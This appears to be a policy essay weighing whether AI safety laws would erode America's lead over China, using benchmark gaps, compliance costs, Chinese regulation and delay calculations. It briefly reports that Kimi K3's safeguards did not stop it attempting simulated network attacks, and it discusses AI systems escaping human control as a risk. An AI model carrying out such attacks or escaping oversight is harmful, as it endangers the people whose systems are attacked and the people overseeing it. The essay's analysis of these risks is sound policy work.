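Abiri's figure for the gap between American and Chinese models is now out of date. He cites Stanford's AI Index for 2025, in which the best American model's lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those percentages come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If the top model's rating was about 1,400, a 1.7% lead is about 24 points, so voters would have preferred it about 53% of the time. Many voters ask ordinary questions that both models answer well, so two models can get similar ratings even if one is much better at difficult work.

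The next edition of the index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and said the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In October, China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). That figure can't have come from Stanford's series, because both recent figures there are lower.

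A gap in months is more useful for judging a delay. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, estimated this gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. It used results from 35 models on 16 sets of tasks to estimate a single ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two scores (CAISI, 2026). The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

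DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only about two months. The government's estimate is more credible because the office chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them weren't public, so developers couldn't easily have trained on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, close to the best American model. But it scored 44% on a private programming test and 46% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 78% and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder suspected the office of a political agenda and disputed its finding that the gap was widening, because independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap.

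The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines results from many tests. It found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer. It scored 158 on Epoch's index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, the group that Eric Schmidt set up after his commission closed. Epoch calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months. Epoch later found that open models were eight points and four months behind closed ones in 2026. That implies a faster pace, which would make the five-point gap only two and a half months. The newsletter Interconnects estimated three to five months.

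Chinese AI still trails American AI at hacking, one of the skills that worry governments most, although Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting a software flaw, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

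America's lead on general tests in mid-2026 was therefore probably three to eight months, and it may have grown since. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lead at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### A short lead that keeps renewing itself

Abiri attributes the narrow gap to how quickly knowledge about AI spreads. Companies publish models, researchers take their experience to new jobs, and the price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. America's much larger private investment in AI has not prevented this. The 2026 Stanford report put that investment at $285.9 billion, compared with $12.4 billion in China (The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026)).

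This is good evidence that no single capability stays American for long, but a country can lose each advantage within months and remain ahead. By Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese developers keep matching American ones several months later, but by then the Americans have advanced further. The second step of the China argument requires that a few months of exclusive use could produce a lasting advantage, and Abiri's figures can't show whether that is true.

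He also treats a short lead as a reason to worry less about speed, but a country with a short lead has less time to spare, as Amodei recognised in his plan for pacing.

### Evidence borrowed from cars, drugs and banks

Abiri's case that rules don't slow innovation relies mostly on other industries.

| Evidence | What it found | Why it says little about AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's programme for managing AI data | Clearing data for use took 58% less time for outside data and 62% less for internal data | The company was reporting on its own programme, which organised data and didn't test models for danger |
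| A British scheme that lets financial firms try out products under supervision | Approval took 40% less time than usual | The comparison is with ordinary approval, not with needing no approval |
| Environmental rules | An analysis of 58 studies found that they encouraged innovation, and California's electric car mandate helped Tesla | The mandate created customers for a new product, which a safety report doesn't do |
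| American drug approval | The median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms | Even the faster review takes longer than America's lead in AI |
| A survey of institutional investors | 57% said clear rules would do most to make the market grow | It asked about digital assets, not AI |

These examples show that a well-staffed regulator with deadlines works faster than a badly run one, but not that a developer with a rule to follow moves faster than one without. Abiri himself mentions the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which by his account raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. His conclusion that a rule's design matters more than its existence is sensible, but it is weaker than his claim that the trade-off between safety and innovation is illusory.

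He doesn't estimate what an AI safety law costs a developer, but a rough calculation suggests that money is not the main problem. If a company assigned 20 people full time to the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, at $500,000 each including overheads, it would spend $10 million a year. The heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, so this would be 2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to them and 0.1% for a company with $10 billion. The headcount and cost per person are invented, but 20 people is probably generous for publishing plans, reporting incidents and helping auditors, since the large labs already run most of the tests they would have to describe.

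The company could lose more than the money it spends on those salaries. If five of the 20 are senior researchers who would otherwise be improving models, it loses work that it can't easily replace by hiring. New compulsory tests would also use computing power. Even so, a company with billions of dollars can usually save time by hiring extra staff.

### What Chinese developers already have to do

Chinese developers faced binding national rules on generative AI before American developers did. This contradicts the assumption, in the third step of the argument, that only American firms carry such burdens. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and that November regulators adopted rules requiring labels on synthetic media. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep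 their models' output in line with "core socialist values".

The known burden is mostly delay. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed the security assessment. He cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed". Abiri also writes that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services were registered by March 2025.

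Beijing has also softened its rules to help the industry. The final 2023 version dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand that output be accurate. The rules cover only services offered to the public, so a lab can train a model and use it internally without waiting for clearance. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri cites her work to show that Beijing deregulates to compete, and a few pages later uses ERNIE Bot to show that Chinese AI is heavily regulated. Both claims are partly true, since Beijing has controlled content strictly but has been more lenient about how fast firms develop AI.

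The rules seem to do less about dangerous capabilities. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to attack computer systems, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

Chinese regulation therefore disproves the claim that only American firms have rules to follow, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that a new American rule would shrink the lead. Chinese developers were already following these rules when Epoch and the American testing office measured the gap, so the measured gap already includes any delay they cause. If a new law slowed American labs by a month and Beijing changed nothing, the American lead would shrink by a month.

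### Ten days or six months

How much a rule matters depends on how long its delay is relative to the lead. The table includes two hypothetical delays to each release: ten days for a company to finish the documents required by a reporting duty, and six months under a licensing scheme. It also includes a 30-day review, the longest that Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 allows. The comparison uses two estimates of the lead, eight months and four, with China's pace held at its current level.

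| Rule | Eight-month lead becomes | Four-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 10 days | About 7 months and 20 days | About 3 months and 20 days |
| Review before release, 30 days | 7 months | 3 months |
| Licence before release, 6 months | 2 months | China is 2 months ahead |

The best score on Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, so ten days corresponds to about 0.4 points. That difference is too small to detect, because the range of uncertainty around a single model's score is often several points wide. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it runs from about 149 to 157. Six months corresponds to seven points, which is more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

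The table probably overstates the loss because it counts a late release as late development. A lab waiting for a licence to release one model can go on training the next and use the finished one internally. Chinese developers who copy American models would have to wait too. SCSP cites a report that one of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. A licence required before training would do more harm because it would stop development.

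The China argument is therefore a serious objection to a six-month licence and a very weak one to a reporting duty. The three state frontier laws mostly impose reporting duties, and none requires a licence. Their effect is also small compared with that of chip policy. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That added delay of six months or more would be at least 18 times the delay assumed here for reporting.

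### What the lost time would protect

Abiri's third assumption is about what America gains from speed. He considers disinformation and cyberattacks first, then biological weapons, then AI systems that escape human control, which is the order in which he expects these dangers. In each case he argues that a lead over China gives little protection and that rules give more. For example, a lead would not stop a terrorist from using an American model to design a pathogen, but testing the model and screening orders for synthetic DNA might.

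He is more convincing about the dangers than about the remedies. To show that labels help detect fake images, he cites a tool that OpenAI reported to be over 95% accurate, even on cropped or resized images. But the tool was built to recognise images from OpenAI's own generator, and a foreign propagandist could use another one. As evidence that models spread out of control, he also claims that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the article he cites is from March 2023 and is about Meta's first Llama model.

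His point about how fast AI spreads also weakens his case for domestic rules. If Chinese developers match each American capability within three to eight months and then give their models away, an American rule can keep that capability from criminals for only about that long. Kimi K3, which no American law can recall, completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The delay is still useful, because software companies can use it to fix flaws before cheap attacks begin.

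Rules do more against the danger of losing control of an AI system. That danger is likely to appear first in the most capable models, which are American, so American law applies where it is needed most. In September 2026, Amodei gave this kind of danger as a reason for slowing down. Someone who takes it seriously would easily accept a ten-day delay, and might accept a six-month delay even if the lead were only eight months.

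### When a few days might matter

Defenders of the China argument can reasonably reply to the ten-day example that nobody proposes just one rule. The delays also add up if a lab starts each model only after releasing the last. A company that releases four models in two years would then lose 40 days, a third of a four-month lead. Three rules that each caused the same delay would eliminate the lead.

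If fifty states each required their own ten-day process and a company had to complete them one after another, a release would be delayed by 500 days. If the company could send the same report to every state at once, the delay would still be ten days, though its lawyers would have more work. The three existing frontier laws are similar enough that complying with them is much closer to the second case.

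The reply's most important claim is that a short lead could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Abiri attributes a version of this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The leader uses its best model to build a better one, which builds an even better one, while any safety discoveries the leader makes become available to everyone. A country that slows down to make those discoveries therefore gives up its advantage and helps its competitor.

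A few months might matter much more if AI research speeds up. If the capability of the best models doubles once a year and China follows the same path four months behind, American models are about 1.26 times as capable as Chinese ones. If research speeds up until capability doubles every three months, the same four-month lead makes them about 2.5 times as capable. At that pace, a ten-day delay to American models would reduce the ratio to about 2.3. A six-month delay would put China two months ahead, with models about 1.6 times as capable as America's.

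Abiri argues that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. The comparison with AI is poor, because a treaty on chemical weapons binds many countries at once, and neither technology improves itself. His stronger argument is that a mistake with a very powerful AI system might be impossible to correct. Faster progress makes such mistakes more likely, because it leaves less time to find problems before the next model arrives.

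Faster progress also makes a slow licence less protective. If capability doubles every three months, a lab that waits six months for approval to release a model will by then have one four times as capable in its own data centre, where the release licence doesn't apply. To catch a dangerous model in time, regulators would need to know what the lab was building during development. Reporting duties and continuous access for outside evaluators can provide that information without making the lab wait.
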